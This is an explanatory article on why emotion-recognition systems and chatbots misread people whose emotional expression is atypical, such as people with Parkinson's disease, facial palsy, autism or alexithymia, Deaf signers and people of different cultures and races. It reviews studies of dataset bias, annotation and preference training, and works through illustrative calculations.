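# How AI systems should treat users whose emotional expression departs from the norm

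## What does it mean for emotional expression to depart from the norm?

Emotional expression is atypical when a person's face, voice, words or behaviour show a feeling in a way that most people around them would not expect. Suppose a user types to a phone company's AI assistant: "My father died on Tuesday. I need to cancel his phone contract." The message contains no word for a feeling. The user may be numb, or grieving badly and working through a list of chores, or long estranged from the father and mostly relieved, or someone who always writes like this. People whose expression is atypical now constantly deal with chatbots, call-centre software and programs that score faces, which developers build mostly from typical people's expression. How a system should respond depends partly on what the difference is.

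Felt emotion is what a person experiences, shown emotion is what they display, and perceived emotion is what an observer takes them to feel. An observer, human or machine, has only the shown emotion and whatever context is available. To infer the felt emotion, the observer has to assume something about how people who feel a certain way usually look, sound or write. If that assumption is wrong for a particular person, measuring their expression more precisely does not help much.

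### Muscles, grammar and illness

Some people express emotion differently because a condition affects how the muscles of their face or voice work. Parkinson's disease often causes hypomimia, a reduction in facial movement. The person blinks less, smiles late or faintly, and can look bored while enjoying the conversation. Facial palsy is weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles. Bell's palsy usually affects one side of the face, and most people recover from it. Moebius syndrome, which is rare and present from birth, usually affects both sides. Dysarthria is speech altered by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles, for instance after a stroke or with cerebral palsy. It can make a voice slurred, quiet or monotonous, removing much of the variation in pitch and loudness that listeners use to judge mood. These conditions don't necessarily change what the person feels. Severity varies widely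 between people with the same diagnosis, and in Parkinson's it can vary within a day as medication wears off.

Deaf signers move their faces a lot, and part of that movement is grammar. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows mark a yes-or-no question, and lowered brows usually go with a question such as "who" or "why". A viewer who does not sign may mistake the first for surprise and the second for anger. Signers also show emotion on their faces, and other signed languages have their own facial grammars.

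Flat affect, a reduced outward display of emotion, occurs in schizophrenia and depression, but it does not show that a person feels little. Many people with schizophrenia describe strong feelings that barely show in their faces and voices, and some antipsychotic drugs stiffen the face further. Depression is less clear, since a slowed, quiet manner may accompany either intense sadness or a real loss of feeling, and some people smile and joke throughout their depression. The same display can accompany quite different inner states, which makes it hard to interpret.

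### Autism and masking

Autism changes expression less uniformly than any of these. One autistic person reports a loss in a flat tone, while another laughs when anxious, flaps their hands with joy, or describes a painful event in exact, unemotional prose. Expression also varies with setting. Miller, Conner and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Mixed-Neurotype Dialogue*, surveyed autistic adults aged 18 to 35 and received 154 responses. Most respondents reported that their surroundings affected their communication at least somewhat, and that loud or unpredictable places could lead to losing words, repeating scripts or withdrawing from the conversation. So a person's manner in a noisy waiting room may be a poor guide to their manner at home, and an even poorer guide to how other people express themselves.

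The stereotype that autistic people are unfeeling poorly matches how they describe themselves. In *I fit the category of the box* (2026), an interview study with autistic women and gender-diverse people, participants described empathy ranging from unusually high to unusually low, and objected that the standard questionnaires overlook the high end.

Many autistic people also mask, which means hiding neurodivergent traits or acting out neurotypical ones to be accepted. ("Neurodivergent" describes someone whose mind works differently from the majority, as in autism or ADHD; "neurotypical" describes someone whose mind does not.) Masking has downsides for the person who does it, and it can also mislead observers, because a smile at the right moment may be rehearsed. When someone masks, typical expression is no more reliable a guide to what they feel than atypical expression is, and an observer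 who is cautious only when an expression looks odd will miss this.

### Alexithymia

Unlike the people described so far, who know what they feel, people with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. Someone with marked alexithymia may notice a tight chest and three nights of poor sleep without recognising fear. When asked how they feel, they may answer "fine" or "tired" in good faith.

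*Improving the measurement of alexithymia in autistic adults* describes alexithymia as a personality trait that people have to varying degrees, with researchers setting a cutoff for what they call high. It is not a diagnosis. Researchers usually measure it with the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, on which people rate statements from 1 to 5 and a total of 61 or more counts as high. Asking people to assess their own inability to report feelings is odd, but Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019), in *Investigating alexithymia in autism*, point to one experiment in which the questionnaire scores agreed well with a measure based on skin conductance (tiny changes in sweating that accompany arousal).

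*Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users* estimates that 12% of the general population has alexithymia. The best-known figure for autistic people comes from Kinnaird and colleagues, who pooled 15 studies and found rates of 49.93% among 366 autistic participants and 4.89% among 348 neurotypical participants. The 4.89% is probably too low as an estimate for the public, because it comes from small groups of volunteers whom researchers had recruited for comparison. A later meta-analysis, *Emotional self-awareness in autism*, found scores above the cut-off in 41.0% of 497 autistic participants and 4.9% of 508 others. Single studies of autistic people range from 33.3% to 63.0%, according to the review *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations* (2026). Estimates are higher for autistic adults at specialist clinics, at 55.7% to 66.2%, and range from 17% to 45.7% in other psychiatric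 groups.

About half of autistic people have alexithymia, or trouble naming their feelings, so knowing that a user is autistic does not establish whether that user has it. Some of what people attribute to autism may be due to alexithymia. *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism* (2026) compared autistic and non-autistic adults on how consistent their emotional experiences were and how finely they told one feeling from another. The groups did not differ on either measure once the analysis accounted for alexithymia.

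It is not clear that a pulse or sweat sensor would measure a person's emotions more accurately than self-report. It could if alexithymia left bodily arousal intact and blocked only the person's awareness of it, which is roughly what researchers have proposed, but the evidence is mixed. *Skin Conductance as an Index of Alexithymic Traits in the General Population* describes a study in which Gaigg and colleagues tried to confirm this idea and instead found alexithymia alongside both impaired awareness and atypical arousal.

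### Culture

People with no diagnosis can also express emotion in ways that depart from someone else's norm, for instance because their cultures differ. Display rules are a culture's norms about which emotions people may show, to whom and how strongly, such as whether a mourner should weep aloud or stay composed in front of guests. Idioms of distress are a culture's customary ways of expressing suffering, often through bodily or social complaints. A Shona speaker in Zimbabwe may speak of *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much". Elsewhere, a patient may tell a doctor about an aching heart or a family quarrel where another patient would say "I'm depressed". Members of a community follow these conventions to different degrees, partly because of differences in age, class, religion, migration and temperament.

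Culture can also affect what the instruments measure. *Designing Coloring-Based Digital Art Therapy to Treat Alexithymia in Chinese College Students* reports an average Toronto scale score of 59.90 among 332 students, just under the usual cut-off, and takes this as a sign that alexithymia is prevalent among them. The same paper notes that China values emotional restraint, so reluctance to express emotion often passes there as normal social behaviour. The average alone cannot show whether the students have unusual trouble knowing what they feel, or whether a questionnaire that asks about describing one's feelings picks up polite restraint as well as alexithymia.

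### The double empathy problem

Everything above places the difference in the person expressing the emotion. The British sociologist Damian Milton objected to that framing in the case of autism. *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (Milton, 2012) defines the "double empathy problem" as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which grows as their ways of perceiving the world diverge. On this account, the misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual and arises from the differences between them.

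Milton argues that people make social meaning together as they interact, so a breakdown cannot be one party's failure to read what was there. Psychologists often treat social meaning instead as a set of existing rules that autistic people fail to read. When non-autistic people turn the empathy they pride themselves on towards an autistic person, it is often "wildly inaccurate", and autistic people can find it invasive, especially when the empathiser ignores their protests. Such breakdowns happen to autistic people every day but are unusual for non-autistic people, who can resolve them in their own minds by labelling the other person as the problem. Autistic people have had to study the majority to get by, so Milton thinks that many of them understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them.

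This was a conceptual argument without an experiment. Researchers have since drawn at least two predictions from it: that non-autistic people will misread autistic people, and that autistic people will read one another comparatively well. The evidence is better for the first prediction.

In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) showed members of the general population video clips of autistic and non-autistic people describing emotional events. Viewers found it significantly harder to track the autistic narrators' emotions, especially when those narrators were happy or sad.

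*Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (Rum, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *Molecular Autism*) is the largest recent test of both. The researchers filmed five autistic and five non-autistic adults telling stories from their own lives, and each storyteller rated what they had felt. Then 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic raters each watched one story from an autistic storyteller and one from a non-autistic storyteller. They rated from moment to moment how pleasant or unpleasant the storyteller's feelings were (their "valence"), along with 12 specific emotions. Accuracy was the agreement between the rater's judgements and the storyteller's own, so it measures how well raters perceived felt emotion only as far as self-report can capture what the storyteller felt.

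Overall, the two groups of raters were equally accurate, though autistic raters were slightly better than non-autistic raters at tracking the valence of autistic storytellers' emotions. In the preprint, this interaction was small (d = 0.13) and just missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = .059). *Autistic individuals might be somewhat better at reading emotions* (Hedrih, 2026), a news account of the published paper, reports the advantage with less qualification, while the press release, *When We Misread Autistic People* (Steigman, 2026), calls it modest, which seems right. The evidence was stronger for a difference in reported empathy. Non-autistic raters reported feeling clearly more empathy for the storytellers (d = 0.67) but were no more accurate.

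Rum and colleagues' supplementary tables give the average accuracy for each storyteller. A score near 1 means that raters followed the storyteller's ups and downs closely, a score near zero means that they did no better than guessing, and a negative score means that their ratings tended to move in the wrong direction. The highest score among the ten storytellers was 0.78 and the lowest was −0.49, and both storytellers were autistic. The lowest-scoring storyteller got negative scores from raters in both groups. One non-autistic storyteller, at 0.04, was also close to unreadable. Based on the variances in the same tables, differences among storytellers account for roughly three-quarters of the variation that group membership leaves unexplained, and differences among raters account for less than 2%.

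The autistic storytellers averaged about 0.20 and the non-autistic ones about 0.42. The gap was not statistically significant, but with five people in each group, only a very large gap would have been. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against what Cheang and colleagues found.

*Mutual (Mis)Understanding* gives the theory less support. In this study, 106 adults, 55 of them autistic, watched conversations between an autistic and a non-autistic person and inferred what each was thinking. Autistic participants were no better at inferring the thoughts of other autistic people, and were less accurate overall than non-autistic participants. Putting a stranger's thoughts into words is a different task from tracking whether they feel good or bad, so the two experiments need not contradict each other. Still, the idea that autistic people have a special ability to read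 one another rests more on their reports about their own lives than on experiments. The first prediction matters more to a designer of AI systems, and it does not depend on the second.

### What "the norm" is

A person's emotional expression departs from the norm when most people in a given population would show the same feeling differently. This is a statistical fact about that population, and it changes with the population chosen. For example, lowering the brows while asking a question is ordinary among signers but odd among hearing strangers.

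People easily assume that the usual way to behave is the right way. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023), 102 non-autistic students rated filmed conversations and tended to rate non-autistic people and their interactions most favourably. Milton explicitly rejects treating the usual as right, arguing that differences in neurology may produce differences in sociality, but that these become a "social deficit" only when compared with an "idealised normative view" of how people interact.

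Some departures from the norm are real difficulties, but not because they are rare. Kinnaird and colleagues, for example, link alexithymia to more anxiety among autistic adolescents and to poorer results from psychotherapy. These harms would be just as bad if nine people in ten had the trait. By contrast, the customer whose father died on Tuesday wrote a message that many people would find oddly cold, but it gave the phone company everything it needed to close the account.

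## Why do models trained on typical expression misread other people?

Suppose the phone company wants its assistant to notice when a customer is distressed. A developer collects messages, pays people to label them, and fits a model that predicts the label from the words. Even without a malfunction, the model may well give a low distress score to the two flat sentences about the father who died on Tuesday. It has learned how distress usually looks in its training data, and most of the people in that data may write differently when they are upset.

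### How the error gets in

The examples themselves can be too narrow, as research on emotional faces shows. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, report that four sources of pictures served two-thirds of the face-perception studies in psychology and neuroscience from 2000 to 2020. Computer scientists have used these pictures too. Most of the pictures show people posing, and some of the posers were never given the name of an emotion, only instructions for moving their muscles, such as wrinkling the nose and pulling down the lower lip for "disgust". The expressions are strong and uniform. None of the four sources includes a sad face looking downwards.

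Posed expressions also differ physically from spontaneous ones. Separate neural systems control voluntary and involuntary facial movement, and brain damage can disable either one alone. Dawel and colleagues describe patients who can smile on request but do not smile when something pleases them. Such a patient would look typical in a posed photograph, despite looking blank in conversation.

Developers can get more variety by collecting pictures from the web. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of what faces reveal about emotion, describes a project that mined more than 7 million online images and found 17 distinct facial configurations that went with the word "happiness" and five that went with "anger". But people with unusual expression may still be too rare in a large collection to affect what a model learns. *Toward Fairness in AI for People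 with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), a position paper, warned that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the data includes them. It offered this as a hypothesis for others to test.

Somebody then has to label each example, often an annotator who never met the person, so the label records the emotion the annotator perceived. The makers of the face databases mostly checked their labels by measuring whether viewers agreed with one another. Agreement shows that viewers share a convention, but it cannot show that they identified the feeling correctly, and people posing an expression usually don't feel the matching emotion.

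If a developer had trained a model on other people's ratings of the least readable storyteller in Rum and colleagues' experiment, the model would have learned to read that person's feelings in reverse. A test that used the same kind of ratings as labels would still have scored the model as accurate.

Annotators often disagree, and developers commonly keep the majority's answer. Suppose one annotator in twenty writes flatly when upset and recognises the same habit in others, and the developer assembles random panels of five. About 23% of panels will include at least one such person, but these people will form a majority on only about one panel in 860, so the finished dataset will lose nearly everything that only they noticed. Keeping every vote would preserve the disagreement but would not settle who was right. Recruiting more autistic annotators might help less than hoped, because the evidence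 that autistic people read one another especially well is weak. Asking the writers what they felt is better, but a writer with alexithymia may not know.

A model can also misread people when its list of categories leaves out what they feel. Barrett and colleagues quote a 2018 description of Microsoft's Emotion API, a commercial service that spread its confidence over categories such as anger, contempt, fear, happiness, sadness and "neutral". A classifier of this kind has to divide 100% of its confidence among its categories, so if a bereaved customer is numb or relieved and neither is on the list, it assigns that confidence to other categories.

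Psychologists have the same problem. In a 2002 meta-analysis of emotion perception, 83 of the 87 studies only asked people to pick from a set of options. Barrett and colleagues point out that people can do well on such tasks by elimination, and that the method has produced apparent agreement even about invented emotions with made-up expressions. People agree less when they have to supply their own words.

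Finally, the developer adjusts the model to make its average error over the training examples as small as possible. If 5% of the examples come from people with an atypical style, a one-point drop in error for everyone else offsets a 19-point rise for them. A flexible model can still learn both styles if something in the input shows which one the person is using, but a two-sentence message to a phone company may not contain such a clue.

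### Preference training

Chatbots usually go through a further stage, called preference training. Raters compare two replies to the same message. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, that gives higher scores to the kind of reply raters chose, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

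P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose that 95% of raters prefer a reply to the bereaved customer that opens with a paragraph of condolence, and 5% prefer one that says "I'm sorry" and explains how to close the account. The fitted gap in score is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in favour of the long condolence. A chatbot that maximises the score will give that reply to every customer who sends this message. The minority's preference makes the gap smaller but doesn't change which reply scores higher.

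The claim that preference training disadvantages people with atypical expression is an inference from how the method works, and these percentages are made up. The inference may not hold, because the reward model sees the whole conversation and could learn to score replies differently for a user who has shown what they want. Developers could test this by asking people with different expressive styles to rank replies to their own messages, then comparing each group's rankings with the reward model's.

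### A worked example

A model can be right on average and badly wrong about a minority, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 users each send one message. 950 users have a typical style and 50 have an atypical one, and 20% of each group are distressed. Typical users write flatly in 10% of distressed messages and 50% of calm ones. Atypical users write flatly in 80% of both.

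Bayes' rule gives the chance that the writer of a flat message is distressed:

P(distressed | flat) = P(flat | distressed) × P(distressed) / P(flat)

For a typical user, this is 0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80) ≈ 4.8%. For an atypical user, it is 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 20%.

| Users | Distressed and flat | Calm and flat | Chance that a flat message means distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (950) | 19 | 380 | 4.8% |
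| Atypical (50) | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 27 | 412 | 6.2% |

A model given only whether a message is flat, and not who wrote it, will learn the figures in the bottom row. For a flat message, it estimates the risk at about 6% for everybody, which is slightly too high for typical users and about a third of the correct figure for atypical users. When an atypical user writes expressively, it overestimates the risk, giving about 31% when the correct figure is still 20%.

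Suppose the company has the assistant check on anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. It will check on everyone who writes expressively and nobody who writes flatly. That catches 173 of the 200 distressed users (86.5%), which might look respectable in a product review, but only two of the ten distressed atypical users.

### Coverage and validity

The threefold error arises because the training data included few atypical users and nothing to identify them. With more examples and some clue to each person's style, such as their earlier messages, the model could learn the correct 20%. More examples alone would not be enough. If the developer raised the atypical share of the training data to half but flatness was still the model's only input, it would put the risk at about 15% for everyone, which is wrong for both groups.

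Fixing coverage would give the company an accurate estimate of the risk, but the company still couldn't tell which ten of the fifty users are distressed. In this example, 20% of atypical users are distressed whether or not they write flatly, so flatness doesn't help identify them. This is a problem of validity, meaning that the signal has little or no connection to the feeling. Scoring another million messages for flatness would only make the 20% estimate more precise. The company would need different evidence, such as what the customer says has happened.

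Real cases mix the two faults. A Deaf signer's face carries plenty of information, and a model could learn to separate grammar from emotion if it had enough examples from signers. Severe hypomimia removes some of that information, so even a model trained on thousands of people with Parkinson's disease might get little from the face. Deployed systems would have to be tested to find out how often they fail either group.

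### How much does a typical face reveal?

Barrett and colleagues argue that weak validity affects everyone, not only people with unusual expression. Their review covers more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. It tests what they call the "common view", that six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) each have a distinctive facial expression from which an observer can infer it.

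That inference runs backwards, from the face to the feeling. An experiment that makes people happy and counts smiles estimates the probability of a smile given happiness. Software that labels a smiling customer "happy" needs the probability of happiness given a smile, and these probabilities can differ greatly. Barrett and colleagues therefore set four conditions for inferring emotion from a face. The expected expression must appear often when the emotion is present (reliability) and seldom when it is absent (specificity). Both results must hold across studies and populations (generalizability), and independent evidence must show that the person is in that emotional state (validity, in a narrower sense than above).

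The evidence that people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion is weak. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the average correlation between the expected facial movements and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. People made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% across individual emotions. Few studies reported how often the same face appeared without the emotion, so how specific each face is to its emotion is mostly unknown.

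Suppose someone is angry 10% of the time and scowls in 22% of their angry moments and 5% of their other moments. A scowl would then mean anger about one time in three, and an observer who relied on scowls would miss 78% of the anger. The 10% and 5% figures are guesses, and most published studies don't provide better ones.

People are no easier to read outside the laboratory. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 showed the full, eye-crinkling smile that many psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with somebody. Posed faces fit the common view better than spontaneous ones, which suggests that posed faces partly reflect what people believe about expression. But even skilled posing varies. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors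 responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

Better software solves only part of this problem. Automated systems can code which facial muscles have moved. In 2017 their accuracy, measured as agreement with human coders, was over 90% on ideal laboratory images but less than 83% on everyday ones. Barrett and colleagues write that such technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions", so even perfect coding of a scowl would not show what the scowl meant.

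Their evidence on how people move their faces comes from healthy adults, infants and children, and from people blind from birth. It does not cover autistic adults or people with Parkinson's disease, but it is still important for them, if indirectly. If faces are weak evidence of emotion even among typical people, then reading emotion from faces is unreliable in general, not just for autistic users.

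### The case for reading faces

Defenders of the link between faces and feelings have a reasonable reply about the size of the effect. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of whether emotions occur together with their predicted expressions and concluded that there was no meaningful association. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on that paper, interprets the same figures as showing an association up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses across personality and social psychology.

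Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.31 is respectable for a theory about why people smile, but it leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained, which is a problem for a system that acts on one customer's face.

Larger and more natural datasets have given defenders of the view that faces convey emotion better evidence than posed photographs did. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants reported at least 21 varieties of emotional experience, and facial movements predicted the average experience of each video very well. The movements meant largely the same thing across cultures, although many expressions in Japan were subtler. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that faces are close to uninformative.

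But the strong result comes from averaging many people's reactions to a video, which mostly cancels out individual differences. The same study found that expressions varied a lot from person to person. The average could help someone choose between two film trailers, but a phone company's assistant has to interpret one customer's expression. When that expression is atypical, the difficulty comes from the individual differences that averaging removes.

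*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had closely similar meanings across cultures. This result concerns perceived emotion, so it is good evidence that viewers share conventions. A model trained on viewers' judgements can learn those conventions very well, but it would then misread the same people the viewers misread.

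Barrett and colleagues think better inference may be possible, and they do not claim that faces are meaningless. They suggest recording one person across many situations, combining facial movement with voice, posture, bodily signals and context, and building a model specific to that person. This might suit someone whose expression is unusual but consistent, but it requires far more surveillance than a phone company could justify. Whether systems should attempt such inference at all is a separate question.

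### How the choice of measure changes the result

Written language adds another difficulty, because two sensible ways of scoring the emotion in the same text can support different conclusions. In *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)*, the psychologist Ryan SangBaek Kim (2026) describes scoring 351,734 stories about relationships posted in English in public online discussions. Kim used a rule-based sentiment model, a program that rates how positive or negative the wording is, so the scores measure the emotion people showed in their writing.

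Kim wanted to know whether more complex stories are also more emotional. In *Robust to Which Measure? (2026)*, a post on Springer Nature's Research Communities site, Kim reports that the answer depended on how the sentence scores were combined. Kim first used the size of a story's net valence, in which positive and negative sentences offset each other, and found a correlation with complexity of −0.061. Kim then tried two measures that count each sentence's strength but not its direction. The average absolute score gave a correlation of 0.186, and the root mean square, which gives extra weight to strong sentences, gave 0.220.

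These effects are all small, as Kim stresses, and even the largest explains less than 5% of the variation. Still, the sign changed, and rerunning the first analysis with a different model or random seed would not have revealed that. Suppose a story has one sentence scored +0.8 and another scored −0.8. Its net valence is zero, the same as a story with no emotional language, but it scores 0.8 on both of the other measures.

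An earlier paper on the same stories shows that the categories can include interpretation too. Kim (2026), in *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives*, compared each story's complexity with the strength of its emotional language. The correlation was 0.009, according to another post on Research Communities by Springer Nature. Kim calls stories with strong emotion and little narrative structure "strategic understatement". The word "strategic" implies a motive, which sentiment scores cannot establish. Some of those writers may have been protecting themselves, and others may just write that way.

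The choice of measure matters when an individual user has mixed feelings. A customer might write that they are relieved their father is gone and ashamed of being relieved. A system that adds up the positive and negative wording could score that message as nearly neutral.

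## How accurately do machines read atypical faces and voices?

In 2019, Guo and colleagues predicted which people emotion recognition software would misread. They expected it to have trouble with the faces of autistic people and people with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, because members of both groups may show emotion unconventionally. They expected the same trouble with people whose facial movement is restricted by stroke, Parkinson's disease or Bell's palsy. They also thought voice software that relies on prosody (the rhythm, stress and pitch of speech) was "likely to fail" with autistic speakers and people with some types of dementia.

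Researchers have since tested some of these groups and a few others, and software has usually done worse on them than on typical people. How much worse is harder to say, because accuracy here only means agreement with a label. The label may be the emotion researchers asked someone to act, or the one an annotator saw in the person's face. Few, if any, of these studies compared the software's answer with the person's own account of what they felt.

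### Facial palsy and posed expressions

*Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* (Parra-Dominguez, Sanchez-Yanez and Garcia-Capulin, 2022) describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues collected images of 45 patients showing six basic emotions. Software identified the emotion correctly 23.89% of the time before it was trained on palsy images and 66.58% afterwards. Guessing among six equally common emotions would be right about 17% of the time, so the software could barely read these faces at first. Even after retraining, accuracy was lower for more severe palsy, at 72.22% for mild cases, 65.83% for moderate and 61.67% for severe.

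The 43-point gain suggests that poor coverage caused much of the original failure, since the faces still held information a model could learn. The lower score for severe palsy is consistent with paralysis also removing some of that information.

Parra-Dominguez and colleagues ran their own simpler test, on facial movements instead of emotions, using photographs of 60 people, 50 with palsy. The movements included raising the eyebrows, closing the eyes and puckering the lips. A network trained only on healthy faces scored 90.71% on healthy faces and 58.96% on palsy faces. One trained on palsy faces scored 90.25% on them. Both 90% figures may be inflated, because the team made extra images by rotating each photograph, then divided the images into training and test sets, apparently without keeping each person's pictures in the same set. The networks may therefore have trained on near-copies of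 their test images, an advantage the healthy-face network did not have with palsy faces.

That test scored answers against the movement that the photographer had requested, so if a patient tried to raise their eyebrows and couldn't, the picture still counted as an eyebrow raise. This is reasonable for a test of movements, but a bigger problem for a test of emotions. When researchers tell an actor to look sad and the software labels the face "sad", the software has recognised a requested display. Software could also get full marks on a posed test and still fail in conversation with patients like those whom Dawel and colleagues describe, who can smile only on request.

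Images collected from the web can still show posed expressions. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined 761 images from two popular web collections and judged 40.9% of them to be posed. The figure is an estimate, based on signs such as a recognisable actor, a plain studio background or a smile without raised cheeks, but it is high enough that developers can't safely assume these collections show spontaneous emotion.

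### Training on a group or on a person

Retraining on other patients helped with facial palsy, but it helped much less in a small study of people with moderate to severe intellectual disabilities. In *Assessing the Efficacy of Deep Learning Approaches for Facial Expression Recognition* (2024), Gaya-Morey, Ramis and colleagues trained 12 neural networks on five standard collections of facial expressions. Most networks scored over 80% on a separate set of 210 ordinary pictures, and the typical score was about 90%. On videos of 12 people with intellectual disabilities, every network scored below 55%, even though the only possible answers were happiness, sadness and anger.

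The researchers then trained the networks on some of the 12 people and tested them on the others. Almost all the networks still scored below 50%. Accuracy rose considerably only when the training data included other clips of the same person. Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that such systems need training on each user, because people with intellectual disabilities differ so much from one another. That is plausible, but a dozen people may also be too few for a network to learn any pattern they share.

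Camera angle may also explain some of the drop. The ordinary pictures showed faces from the front, while some of the videos were shot from too high or showed people facing away. The participants were reacting to material that researchers had chosen to evoke feelings, which is better than posing, but the labels still recorded the expressions that annotators saw.

The result may not apply to every kind of intellectual disability. Gaya-Morey and colleagues cite a network by Paredes and colleagues that was trained on 1,200 images of children with Down syndrome and averaged 91.4% on such children's spontaneous expressions. A newer study, *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025), tested how two commercial services judged gender and age and what descriptive labels they assigned, but did not test emotion recognition. It used 200 images of people with the syndrome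 and 200 of people without it. The services more often mistook adults with Down syndrome for children.

### Autistic faces

There is less evidence about how accurately software reads autistic people's expressions than the number of studies suggests, because researchers often use the software to measure expressions rather than test its accuracy. In *Automatic Recognition of Posed Facial Expression of Emotion in Individuals with Autism*, Manfredonia, Bangerter and colleagues (2019) asked 144 autistic people and 41 typically developing people to make faces for named emotions, and used a program called FACET to measure their muscle movements. The groups differed when asked to look happy, scared, surprised or disgusted, but not when asked to look angry or sad. The study compares how the two groups pose, but it gives no accuracy figure because the researchers did not check FACET's readings.

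*Group Differences in Facial Emotion Expression in Autism* (Capriola-Hall, Wieckowski and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 autistic and 20 typically developing young people and reported that the autistic group made more errors in expressing emotion. An error meant that a machine classifier's label for the face didn't match the expected emotion, so the same mismatches could equally be counted as the machine's errors.

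There is some reason to doubt that machines read atypical faces accurately. In *Hugging Rain Man*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) had two experts code facial movements in about 10,000 video frames of seven autistic children, then ran two free tools, OpenFace and Py-Feat, on the same frames. The tools averaged only about 0.3 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed movements and false alarms. They scored 0.58 and 0.53 on the upward pull of the lip corners in a smile, but both scored zero on the downward pull that often goes with sadness, which was rare in these recordings. The study tested no typically developing children, and both tools were trained mainly on adults, so the children's age may explain much of the failure. The results also provide no direct evidence about FACET, a different program.

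A simple correction for autism would work badly because autistic people's spontaneous expressions can be either more or less intense than is typical. Bangerter, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder*, showed three short, funny videos to 124 autistic and 41 typically developing people. The software FACET detected slightly less smiling in the autistic group on average (r = −0.17). But a clustering algorithm divided the autistic participants into 35 who smiled more intensely than the typical group and 89 who smiled less.

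The algorithm sorted people by how strongly they smiled, so this split is weak evidence that there are two types of autistic people. But the spread still matters for a system that raises its estimates of autistic users' enjoyment on the theory that their smiles understate it. If everyone enjoyed the videos about equally, that system would adjust in the wrong direction for more than a quarter of this sample.

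*Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos* (Rasool, 2026) used a model to label the facial emotion in 1,000 frames from 100 home videos, 50 of autistic and 50 of neurotypical people. Human annotators labelled a frame instead whenever the model gave no answer or its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.9, they labelled 59.7% of the frames. This figure measures how often the model gave no answer or fell below the threshold, not how often it was wrong, since a label with 85% confidence can still be correct. The figure also combines both groups, so it cannot show whether the model found autistic faces harder to classify.

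Rasool tried to predict which videos showed autistic people. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.54 with the software's labels alone and 0.76 with human help. The human labels may have captured something the software missed, but a label can help predict a diagnosis without correctly identifying the emotion.

### Race

Software can also misread people whose expressions are ordinary. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both rated Black players as showing more negative emotion than white players. The study used 400 photographs, according to Rhue's article in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. On average, Face++ rated Black faces as twice as angry as white faces, and Microsoft's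 service rated them as three times as contemptuous.

Face++ gave two of the players, Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward, almost identical smile scores of 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. Yet it rated Collison, who is Black, as 27% angry and Hayward, who is white, as 0.13% angry. Face++ showed this kind of gap however much the players smiled. With Microsoft's service, the gap was mostly in ambiguous expressions and shrank as smiles widened.

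Rhue tested whether the emotion score changes with race when the smile score stays the same. This comparison does not require knowing what the players felt, which nobody knows. A smile score does not describe the whole face, so some players with equal smile scores may have differed around the eyes or brows. That could explain the gap in a single pair, but it is less convincing for a pattern across hundreds of standard portraits.

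Those services are now eight years old, but Khan and Stinson found a similar pattern in two newer research models, tested on a large set of faces labelled by perceived race. Among the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23.4% of those perceived as White were smiling, compared with 33% of those perceived as Black and 37.7% of those perceived as Southeast Asian. The gap was wider for neutral expressions, which appeared on 32.7% of the negatively labelled faces perceived as White and 51.2% of those perceived as Black.

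These percentages are not error rates. If the set contained more smiling photographs of one group, that group would have more smiles among its negative labels even if the models were equally likely to label any smile negative. A better comparison would be the share of each group's smiling faces that the models labelled negative.

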